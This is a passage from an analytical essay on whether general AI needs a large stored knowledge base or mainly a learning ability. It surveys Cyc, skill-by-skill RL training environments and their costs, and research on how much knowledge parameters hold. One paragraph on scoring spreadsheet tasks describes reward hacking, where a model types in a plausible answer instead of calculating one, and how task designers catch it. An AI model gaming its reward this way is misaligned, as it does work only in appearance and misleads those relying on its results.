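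By these figures, a trade requires very little knowledge compared with the base. Even 2,000 rules are only 0.2% of a million, and 1,000 trades of that size would need two million, though this comparison is rough because rules and frames differ in size. But the rule counts are for narrow tasks, and a nurse or pharmacist has many tasks. If each occupation consists of a hundred such tasks, the total rises to 200 million rules, or 200 times the base, though tasks shared between occupations would reduce it. A small base can therefore be enough to start learning any job and still be a tiny part of what all the jobs require.

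John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", read a draft and doubted that knowledge would accumulate so smoothly. In a June 1987 letter to the two authors, he discussed Mycin, an expert system for bacterial infections that had no representation of events happening over time or of bacteria as organisms. He asked whether someone could add these as new rules or would have to rebuild the system on a new foundation. He guessed that it would need rebuilding, though most of the old rules could be saved. He also asked how a system with information about horses and about children's parties, but nothing connecting the two, would plan pony rides for a birthday. It would have to account for the children's ages, who goes first, and what to do about the frightened ones. New employees face combinations like this all the time, so a base of knowledge is of little use to a learner who can't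 combine its parts.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made a deeper objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from the broad intuition that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge to detailed engineering, without asking what knowledge is. He held that a statement's meaning depends on the situation and on how someone uses it, so a store of sentences unconnected to perception or action would not amount to understanding. If he was right, a machine might have to acquire much of its base of knowledge by doing things.

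### Cyc and the base built by hand

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a machine that knew little would learn slowly. Lenat's earlier discovery programs had made some interesting finds and then run out of ideas. So the two researchers planned to enter a broad base of knowledge by hand. They expected the machine to learn faster after that, first by reading and eventually by doing its own research.

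Lenat had begun the first stage in 1984 with Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, paying most attention to what the writer had assumed readers already knew. For a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, they would record that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal, and then that commercial products are generally worth more than their inputs. Such facts seldom appear even in children's books. Lenat (1995) gave other examples, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

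One general rule could replace many specific ones. Lenat's team gave Cyc a rule that any two professions are probably independent unless one is a specialised form of the other. For 1,000 professions, this covers nearly 500,000 pairs. Even with such rules, the work took far longer than planned. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), gives totals to compare with the 1987 forecast.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
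|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Time | About 10 years | 40 years |
| Size | Under a million frames | 30 million assertions |

Since one frame holds several assertions, the sizes may be closer than they look. On average, an assertion cost about $7, and one person produced about 60 in a working day. The total labour was nearly the 3,000 person-years that Turing had wanted to avoid. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon know enough to learn by reading and to run its own experiments, but it never did, and Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence.

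Cyc attracted paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, and quotes a former colleague who thinks most people have used techniques that originated in the project. But people still had to prepare Cyc for new work. Getting it to find patients for the clinic's studies involved adding new information and building a new interface, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). A school leaver in the same office would have learned much of that information by asking colleagues.

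Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against building a knowledge base by hand than against having one. Lenat and Feigenbaum had assumed that existing methods of reasoning and learning were good enough and only knowledge was lacking. Cyc therefore tested a base without the powerful learning ability that the argument also requires. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but regarded how to encode and use it as separate questions.

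In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain hopes. Language models, which are bigger networks, later learned from text that half a table isn't a table. People hardly ever write this down, but knowing it affects what they do write. So machines began learning by reading without the hand-built knowledge base that was supposed to come first. Lenat later argued for combining language models with a common-sense engine like Cyc.

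Language models know far more than any school leaver, so their success doesn't show that a school leaver's base would have been enough. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that can reason but has given up most memorised facts. His proposal depends on whether a much smaller store of knowledge would be enough.

### Learners sent out to work

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who helped choose the term AGI, dismissed projects like Cyc long before language models. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, argued that a system shows general intelligence by acquiring knowledge and skills and applying them well, whatever it knows at the start. With such a system, much of the effort put into huge databases would be wasted, because the system could collect the knowledge itself and keep it up to date. Customers could train it for a new job without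 programming. Voss admitted that flexibility has a drawback. He thought that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also made it learn languages and direct air traffic.

*Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) reports a later test of Aigo, a system that started with only a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". Aigo was given 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones, and then asked 737 questions. It answered 89% correctly, against 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and under 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4. This shows that a system with a small base can learn new facts, but learning a trade takes much more than remembering, for example, that someone no longer wants a dog. Voss's company designed and scored the test, and GPT-4's context window of 8,000 tokens was probably too short for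 all the statements and questions. Voss and Jovanović's plan for reaching "Graduate" level includes adding much more common knowledge, so even this approach requires a substantial base.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in November 2025. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the term AGI had misled people, because by its usual meaning "a human being is not an AGI". People, he argued, have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by continuing to learn. He imagined producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to start, and sending one copy to become a programmer and another to become a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

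Sutskever compared existing models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel agreed that a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models generalised dramatically worse than people, and expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that could learn as well as a human.

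Sutskever described a machine that learns but not the engineering behind the learning, and *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post, objects to this omission. In the interview, he said that he had many opinions about the question, but that people no longer discuss all machine learning ideas freely and circumstances made it hard to go into detail. He took human learning as proof that a solution exists, though he allowed that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce. The human example shows that such a learner is possible, but not that anyone is close to building one or that it would be cheap to run.

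### Time, feedback and teachers

No person learns every trade, but this may be mostly for lack of time. Someone who spent four years on each could learn about twelve between the ages of 18 and 66. Copies of an AI could each learn different trades, so automating the whole economy doesn't require one mind that knows them all. Patel suggested that a company could then combine what the copies had learned into a single model able to do every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but expected companies to specialise instead, because one that had spent heavily on mastering litigation would be hard to catch up with and its rivals would rather look for another niche. Either outcome would be compatible with the view that a human-level base and the ability to learn are enough.

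It is less certain that the same ability serves every trade. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, picking up a new job and spotting the trick in a maths problem are really one skill. Tests of general mental ability do predict performance across a wide range of occupations, which suggests some common factor. But a 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation at about 0.3, which would account for only about a tenth of the differences between workers. (People in the same job have usually passed similar hurdles to get it, which makes the effect harder to measure.)

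Manual work may depend on abilities that people don't learn. Sutskever thought evolution had given humans a lot of help with vision and movement, and that robots seemed far from learning new physical skills in the real world as quickly as people do. He saw people's skill at mathematics and programming as better evidence of general learning ability, since evolution had no time to prepare us for either. So the argument is stronger for bookkeeping than for welding. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) avoids the difficulty by aiming for a machine with human-level thinking but limited senses and dexterity, though such a machine couldn't do many jobs.

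Expertise also takes years of feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where there are regular patterns and they have a chance to learn them. An anaesthetist sees within minutes whether a dose was right, but a pharmacist who approves a doubtful prescription may never hear what happened to the patient. A machine doing the pharmacist's job wouldn't find out either unless someone followed up.

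Copies could shorten the wait if they pooled their experience. A thousand copies in a thousand hospitals would see as many prescriptions in a day as one pharmacist sees in about four years of work. But they couldn't make results arrive sooner. Each experiment takes months or years, and scientists need the results to decide what to try next. Voss and Jovanović imagined a million copies of a cancer expert working on the disease together, but Lenat and Feigenbaum had already pointed out that a million people wouldn't find a cure in a fraction of a second. Sutskever expected diminishing returns from copies because research benefits from people who think differently, and he wasn't sure how much literal copies of himself would add.

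Trainees also need people to show them the work and correct their mistakes. Experienced staff will usually help a trainee who will soon share the load, but, like the hospital technician, they may refuse to train their own replacement. Copying makes such refusals less effective, because a machine can learn what a whole profession knows from the few members who are willing to teach, whereas Mahoney's plan needed nearly everyone to cooperate. Refusals still matter for local knowledge. If the four people who know about the surgeon and the phone don't tell the machine, it will have to find out from unanswered messages.

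## The case that written knowledge and training skill by skill are enough

AI laboratories already pay accountants, lawyers and doctors to write exercises for models to practise on, and every copy of a trained model then has the skill. On this view, pretraining supplies most of what people have written down. Developers then repeatedly look for valuable skills the model still lacks and train them into the next version. A few hundred bookkeepers could be enough to teach bookkeeping, and the model would never have to learn on the job as a person does.

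Mechanize, a start-up that launched in April 2025, wants to apply skill-by-skill training to the whole economy. In its founding statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere*, the company promises simulations that "capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks with no clear criteria for success. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers, though the company would start with office work.

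### How a model learns one skill

To train AI to build financial models, the spreadsheets analysts use to forecast a company's accounts and estimate its value, a developer first needs to know what the AI gets wrong. Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, tests AI on financial work and builds environments around the failures, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). In August 2026, Halluminate published results for seven leading models on 88 tasks from the checks that buyers make before acquiring a company. The best average score was 51%. One task required revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the notes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Across the benchmark, models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on out-of-date information.

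Suppose similar tests show that a model's forecasts break whenever someone changes an assumption. The developer then needs somewhere for the model to practise, such as a working copy of Excel. For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at laboratories and companies that build training environments in early 2026. They report that one such copy might support hundreds of tasks.

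A finance professional then writes the tasks. Contractors usually also supply the expected solutions and scoring rules, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One task might provide three years of a retailer's accounts and ask for a five-year forecast. The model could earn points if the balance sheet balances, if its valuation is within 1% of the expert's, and if the valuation changes correctly when the scorer raises sales growth from 4% to 6%. The last check would catch a model that had typed in a plausible answer instead of calculating one. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, and said preventing it takes many rounds of revision. A second expert may also attempt the task without seeing the answer, to make sure it is possible.

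Next, the model attempts the task many times. A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt's score, *r*, with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of 64 attempts pass, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so each pass gets an *A* of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 64 pass or all fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted models to pass at least 2–3% of the time at the start. At 2%, a group of 64 has a 73% chance of containing at least one pass (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

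Developers can also train the model to imitate successful attempts, which helps when good examples are easier to produce than a reliable scorer. Before release, they need to test it on companies and files it hasn't practised on, since it may have learned only the quirks of the exercises.

Expert systems also improved because specialists corrected their mistakes, but somebody had to write each correction as a rule. Here the expert only has to recognise a good forecast, and the model learns to produce one without being given rules.

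### What the training costs

Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to Kourabi and Patel. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

Practice costs money too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated how much a laboratory would spend on computing to train a model on one task. They expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens each within a year, which would cost $7.50 per attempt at $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts the cost is $480, and using the task in five training runs brings it to $2,400. They argued that a laboratory spending that much would be foolish to save money on the task itself. Mechanize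 sells tasks, so it benefits if laboratories agree. The estimate also uses the price at which a laboratory could have sold the computing time, which may be well above what the time costs the laboratory.

These figures give a rough price for the spreadsheet skill, assuming that it takes 300 tasks.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the spreadsheet program | As expensive as a good copy of Slack | $300,000 |
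| Expert tasks | 300 at $1,000 each | $300,000 |
| Computing | 300 at $2,400 each | $720,000 |
| Total | | $1.32 million |

That is about $13 per copy when spread over 100,000 copies of the model, far less than it costs to train an analyst. The next spreadsheet skill would be cheaper because the developer could reuse the program. But a laboratory may have to keep paying as its models improve. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. At that rate, they would be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years.

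Total spending is harder to establish because published figures often combine environments with other expert work. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's investor analysis *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at only tens of millions a year. Mercor, which recruits experts for laboratories, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents that The Information saw. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling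 firms.

These are large sums for exercises but small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026. The programme also takes far less of people's time than Mahoney's plan would. If Mercor had spent all its revenue from half a year on experts at $100 an hour, it would have bought about six million hours of their time. Mahoney's interviews would take roughly 25 million times as many hours.

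### Which jobs it covers

Developers began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. Barber and Denain found fast-growing demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports, making slides and updating customer records. Kourabi and Patel describe environments for accounting, medical records and chip design, as well as rising spending on photography, music and design.

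OpenAI's GDPval, a test of practical work, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped write them. At the start of 2026, graders rated the work of GPT-5.2, then the best model, as equal to or better than an expert's about 71% of the time. But a few dozen tasks per occupation can't cover everything people in that occupation do, and the test favours work that someone can complete on a computer in several hours.

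In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than 800 occupations in the United States and says each includes work on which nobody has yet evaluated models. Foody also argues that an AI agent will fail unless it knows both how people do a task (occupational knowledge) and how a particular company does it (local knowledge). Mercor sells training and tests for both kinds of knowledge, so it has reason to stress what models lack.

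Some vendors now buy records of how particular companies work. The Paris start-up Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal for emails, chats and project files, mostly from companies with 50 to 500 employees, according to *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026). Ooak gives each person the same false name throughout, so that a model can follow a decision from one program to another. It can also link an inventory order to evidence of whether the goods arrived, which gives a way to score the model's choices.

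About 70 organisations had signed up by December 2026. That is a tiny sample of the world's firms, but the third position doesn't require a complete collection. If most offices handle late deliveries in similar ways, a model can learn the general method from a few dozen of them, though it would still have to find out which supplier a new employer trusts.

### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Legg and Sutskever, took the growth of this industry as a sign that AGI was still some way off. By AGI he meant a system that could completely automate about 95% of jobs in knowledge work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that it makes little sense to expect AGI soon and also be enthusiastic about training models skill by skill. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't,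 AGI isn't near. People don't need to rehearse with every program they might use, so in his view a model that does must lack some ability that people have.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. A laboratory that spends $1.3 million on training exercises for a spreadsheet skill may earn the money back within a year, even if a better learner later makes the exercises obsolete. Patel himself thought human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years, which would leave plenty of time to profit from them.

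Patel considered the reply that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. He agreed for browsers and other widely used tools, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company. He described a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that the work depends on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that nobody would build a training programme for each such small task. Even at a tenth of the cost of the spreadsheet skill, a programme for one laboratory's slides would cost $132,000, while a technician can learn the task from a colleague.

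Patel concluded that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job. That may be too strong for narrow, repetitive jobs, but the macrophage example shows where training skill by skill becomes uneconomic. A general model would have to learn the last part of the job from instructions or a few examples. It wouldn't need a separate programme for each laboratory, but its developers would be relying on some ability to learn.

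Other people defend the industry as a route to automated AI research, arguing that models could practise programming and experiments until they were good enough to discover how to build a human-like learner. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for the better part of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so laboratories that teach models to make slides must expect them to remain poor learners. In a reply beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader answered that the models only have to speed up ordinary research. If the missing advance is 5 to 15 years away at the usual pace, they might reduce the wait to one to three years.

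Work on slide-making is weak evidence of what AI laboratories believe. A company can sell AI that makes slides while another of its teams works on a system that learns better, and it would want the revenue whether or not that research succeeded.

### A pipeline for filling gaps

Patel drew on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. When a new model outperforms an old one that used the same amount of computing power, people usually credit better algorithms, but better exercises can have the same effect. Millidge saw the billions of dollars going to experts as a large-scale return to expert systems. He reasoned that if models need so many carefully made examples, they still lack the core learning ability that AGI requires, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

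One respondent to Millidge agreed that the progress came from data but said that it still counted. The respondent described laboratories as a huge pipeline that finds economically valuable skills AI lacks, collects data or builds environments for them, and includes these in the next big training run. Such a pipeline might automate most jobs within a decade or so, and then new jobs as they appeared, even if the models still learned far less efficiently than people. AI could also do more and more of the pipeline's work, such as writing the software for environments.

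On this argument, the laboratory and its models do the learning together. The reader who answered Patel similarly suggested that a group of AI agents could notice from customers' complaints that it lacks a skill, then build the exercises itself. The group might need 1,000 times as much practice as a person. If a person needs 1,000 hours to learn the skill, the group would then need a million hours, which 10,000 copies could complete in 100 hours each.

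This works only if the copies can practise separately and learn the results quickly. The same reader conceded that nobody could learn to win a war by sending 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. Long projects have a milder version of this problem. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether training for a month-long job would need an environment that runs for a month, and how it could reproduce the real people involved. Sixty-four attempts at such a job would contain more than five years of simulated work. A simulation can skip the waiting, but the responses of colleagues and customers would then be guesses. Another participant in the exchange with Millidge thought a project is more than a bundle of tasks, so models could master most of the tasks and still be unable to replace a manager.

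### Does practice carry over to other skills?

The pipeline would need far fewer tasks if practising one skill improved others, an effect called transfer. Suppose the first skill takes 300 tasks to learn, and each later skill takes 1% fewer than the one before. A thousand skills would then take about 30,000 tasks (300 ÷ 0.01), compared with 300,000 without transfer. The 500th skill would take only about two. Skill-by-skill training would have made the model a fast learner, and Patel's dilemma would no longer hold.

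Patel's critic thought that practice in enough different environments might teach models to manage in unfamiliar situations, keeping notes as they go, just as pretraining on text about every subject gave them a general understanding of the world. The defender of the pipeline pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had become better at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it.

Controlled experiments give this view some support. Maggie Huan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved in other subjects, while a version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. But they used a fairly small model, and exam-style subjects are more alike than jobs such as accounting and nursing.

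The evidence from 2026 is less direct, because laboratories keep their training data private. GPT-5.2's results across 44 occupations would suggest substantial transfer if it had trained only on mathematics and code. But Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements in spreadsheets and slides to additional RL training. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics exercises are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. A researcher at a smaller laboratory wanted similar tasks that draw on common skills, which suggests that transfer is strongest between similar kinds of work.

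Shao notes in the report on Ooak that a laboratory may need fewer examples if its models can apply what they learn to related work. But Mercor's revenue rose steeply in 2026, so laboratories evidently still found specialised practice worth buying. They may also have been adding new occupations faster than this transfer reduced the examples needed for each, and revenue figures can't separate the two effects.

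Halluminate's results are more informative, although a company that sells financial training has a reason to publish a hard test. Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with finance. The models missed instructions and used information that later messages had replaced, even though keeping track of changes is a large part of programming, which they had practised more than almost anything else. A human programmer who has learned to check for the latest version of a file will usually do the same with a contract.

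## Whether reasoning ability can be separated from stored knowledge

Andrej Karpathy thinks models apply their skills poorly in new situations partly because they remember too much. If he is right, developers could build a small, cheap base model and let it look up whatever a job requires. But if reasoning depends on having absorbed a great deal of knowledge, the base model has to be large, and a machine like the school leaver might cost nearly as much as one trained on everything.

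### The cognitive core

In Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said pretraining does two unrelated things. A model picks up facts, and it develops general methods, such as working out a pattern from a few examples in its context window. He wants to keep the methods and delete most of the facts. He guessed that the resulting cognitive core would need about a billion parameters, when leading models had about a trillion. If asked a factual question, it would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up.

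Karpathy argued that heavy memorisation does harm. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. People's poor memories force them to look for patterns, while a model can fall back on something it has seen before. When he was writing an unusual program, coding assistants kept trying to restore a standard routine that he had deliberately replaced.

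Karpathy blamed the size of models on their training data, because a random web page is mostly rubbish and a model uses up parameters memorising it. Stronger models could select better data, and developers could use distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one's probabilities for every possible next token. Patel thought the core might be far smaller than a billion parameters, since OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy resisted this, saying a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up. So his core would still contain something like the human-level base.

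In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea of separating reasoning from stored knowledge but doubts that it will work. He points out how much small models have improved. A Gemma model 58 times smaller than GPT-3 scores about 65% on MMLU, a broad exam on which GPT-3 scored about 44%. But people learn techniques from concrete examples and can apply them more generally only after a lot of practice. The technique may still depend on those examples, in which case a model that lost them would lose the technique too.

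Goedecke also cites Anthropic's research on how models work internally. When answering questions about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also has recognisable patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts, and these take many parameters, a billion parameters may not be enough, however good the training data is. The worry about examples is less serious, because a model might train on millions of them and keep mainly what they have in common, as people seem to do.

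### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, totaling about 47 bits of information per person. They trained models on short biographies of these people, worded differently each time, and calculated how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

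In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, and no string gave any clue to another. The team calculated how much a trained model could compress the strings and found that it could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The difference probably comes from what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, although their models also had to learn English sentences and connect a name with a fact however it was worded. Morris and colleagues counted every bit their models stored, and those models only had to memorize exact sequences. Two bits per parameter is therefore the better guide to knowledge a model can use, although the training methods also differed and neither team isolated the cause.

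At two bits per parameter, the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated for one person fit in half a billion parameters, so Karpathy's core could store everything an adult remembers with half its parameters. Even if only 1% of what each person knows is unique to them, all human knowledge would come to 8 × 10¹⁶ bits and need 4 × 10¹⁶ parameters. That is 25,000 times as many as a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, roughly the size of the largest open models by mid-2026. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would still need about 2.2 × 10¹⁶. Rarely repeated facts also take more parameters to store, and what only one person knows would hardly ever appear in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the useful knowledge their models stored after 100 exposures to a twentieth of what they stored without junk. When a special token marked the useful text,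 the models stored half as much as without junk.

Storing the same bits outside a model would be easy. They come to 10 petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred large hard disks, or perhaps a few thousand if stored as ordinary text. A small base model could therefore have access to far more information than any model can memorise, if someone had collected it and the model could find what it needed.

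Experiments by Morris and colleagues also give Karpathy's argument some support. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to predict new text better. One explanation is that a full model has to save space by storing what different passages have in common. But developers can fill a model by adding data as well as by making it smaller. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits, while 15 trillion tokens contain roughly 60 trillion bits. Models trained on that much text are well past their capacity, so a shortage of capacity hasn't been enough to stop the habit Karpathy complains about.

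### Facts and reasoning by model size

Progress in training has affected factual knowledge and reasoning differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions. Some questions asked for common knowledge, others for obscure facts such as the founding year of a minor museum or the speciality of a little-known computer scientist. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and the fitted line rises from about 24% at a billion parameters to 72% at a trillion.

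Li then compared models of the same size released between September 2023 and June 2026. The newer ones knew hardly any more facts, gaining about 0.1 points a month, which could be chance. Over a similar period, the scores of same-size models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that call for reasoning, rose by about two points a month. So developers have kept improving how well models of a given size reason, but not how many facts they know.

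The contrast may be less sharp for knowledge used at work. Li chose facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. Li also took the GPQA scores from the developers, who may have trained on similar questions. A model that reasons well can partly work out much occupational knowledge, such as the reduced doses for patients with kidney disease, so it should need less storage for it than for the founding dates of museums.

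Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from late 2024, shows how far reasoning ability and stored knowledge can diverge. Microsoft trained it heavily on exercises and explanations written by other models. It scored 56% on GPQA, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%. Part of that gap arose because Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions instead of guessing. Phi-4 also had substantial knowledge, since GPQA questions require a good deal of physics, chemistry and biology as well as reasoning.

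### Moving facts out of the model

Researchers at Apple tried to separate rare facts from common knowledge during training (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*). They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into topics and narrower subtopics, each with its own block of parameters. For each question, the system added the blocks for its topic to a small main model, increasing the model's size by about a tenth. For comparison, the team tested each main model with an equally large block that stayed the same for every question.

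| Main model's parameters | Common knowledge, same block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks | Specific knowledge, same block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The common-knowledge tests mostly involve reading a passage or working out what a sentence refers to, while the specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science. Fetched blocks added about four points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge. They helped most with rare facts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 17% to 83% for the chemical elements that web pages mention least. Using a larger main model improved both sets of scores by more than the fetched blocks did, so outside memory could replace some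 of the model's stored facts but could not make up for a smaller size.

One comparison supports Karpathy's claim that memorisation gets in the way. A 410-million-parameter model trained alongside the memory bank scored 55.5% on common knowledge even without fetching anything from it, compared with 53.2% for a model trained on as much text without a memory bank. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts into the bank freed the main model for other things. But the higher-scoring model also had 12% more parameters in use, which may explain some of the difference.

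DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found a similar effect in larger models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a table for looking up short sequences of tokens, such as parts of "Princess of Wales". Without such a table, a model uses several layers of processing to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one with 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table and one with no table. The table raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 48.8% to 50.7%. The gain was larger on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, where the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%.

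When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension, so the table held most of the facts but little of the ability to read. They drew no such conclusion about reasoning, because suddenly removing the table disrupts a model trained with it. The results fit Karpathy's idea that memory work competes with reasoning, but this model reasoned better because it could store knowledge more efficiently, whereas Karpathy wants models to store less. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, reports that the effect of this kind of lookup depends on the layer and the stage of processing at which a model receives the stored information.

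Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, came closer to Karpathy's plan by putting 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia in a separate database. Their models learned to write a query, such as one for Napoleon's birthplace, and training didn't reward them for memorising the answer. The team then had the models write short biographies and measured the percentage of claims that were true. A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2, which is about 18 times as large. General language understanding stayed about the same. The database hardly helped their 382-million-parameter model when it had to complete a factual statement with the right word on the first try. It scored 34.6% on that test, compared with 44.4% for Llama 2.

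All these models except DeepSeek's were tiny, and none did anything as demanding as a job. The experiments show that developers can move many facts out of a model without damaging its grasp of language, and that doing so may even improve it. They don't show how well a billion-parameter model could reason.

### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on old documents lacks most modern facts but may still have learned to reason. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as the modern model at understanding language and handling numbers, but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the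 overall gap.

The team also showed models trained on old text a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and changed a plus sign to a minus to make the function that decodes it. This suggests some understanding of how to reverse an operation. But models trained on web pages, which include plenty of code, did far better, so at this size, having seen programs before helped much more than general ability.

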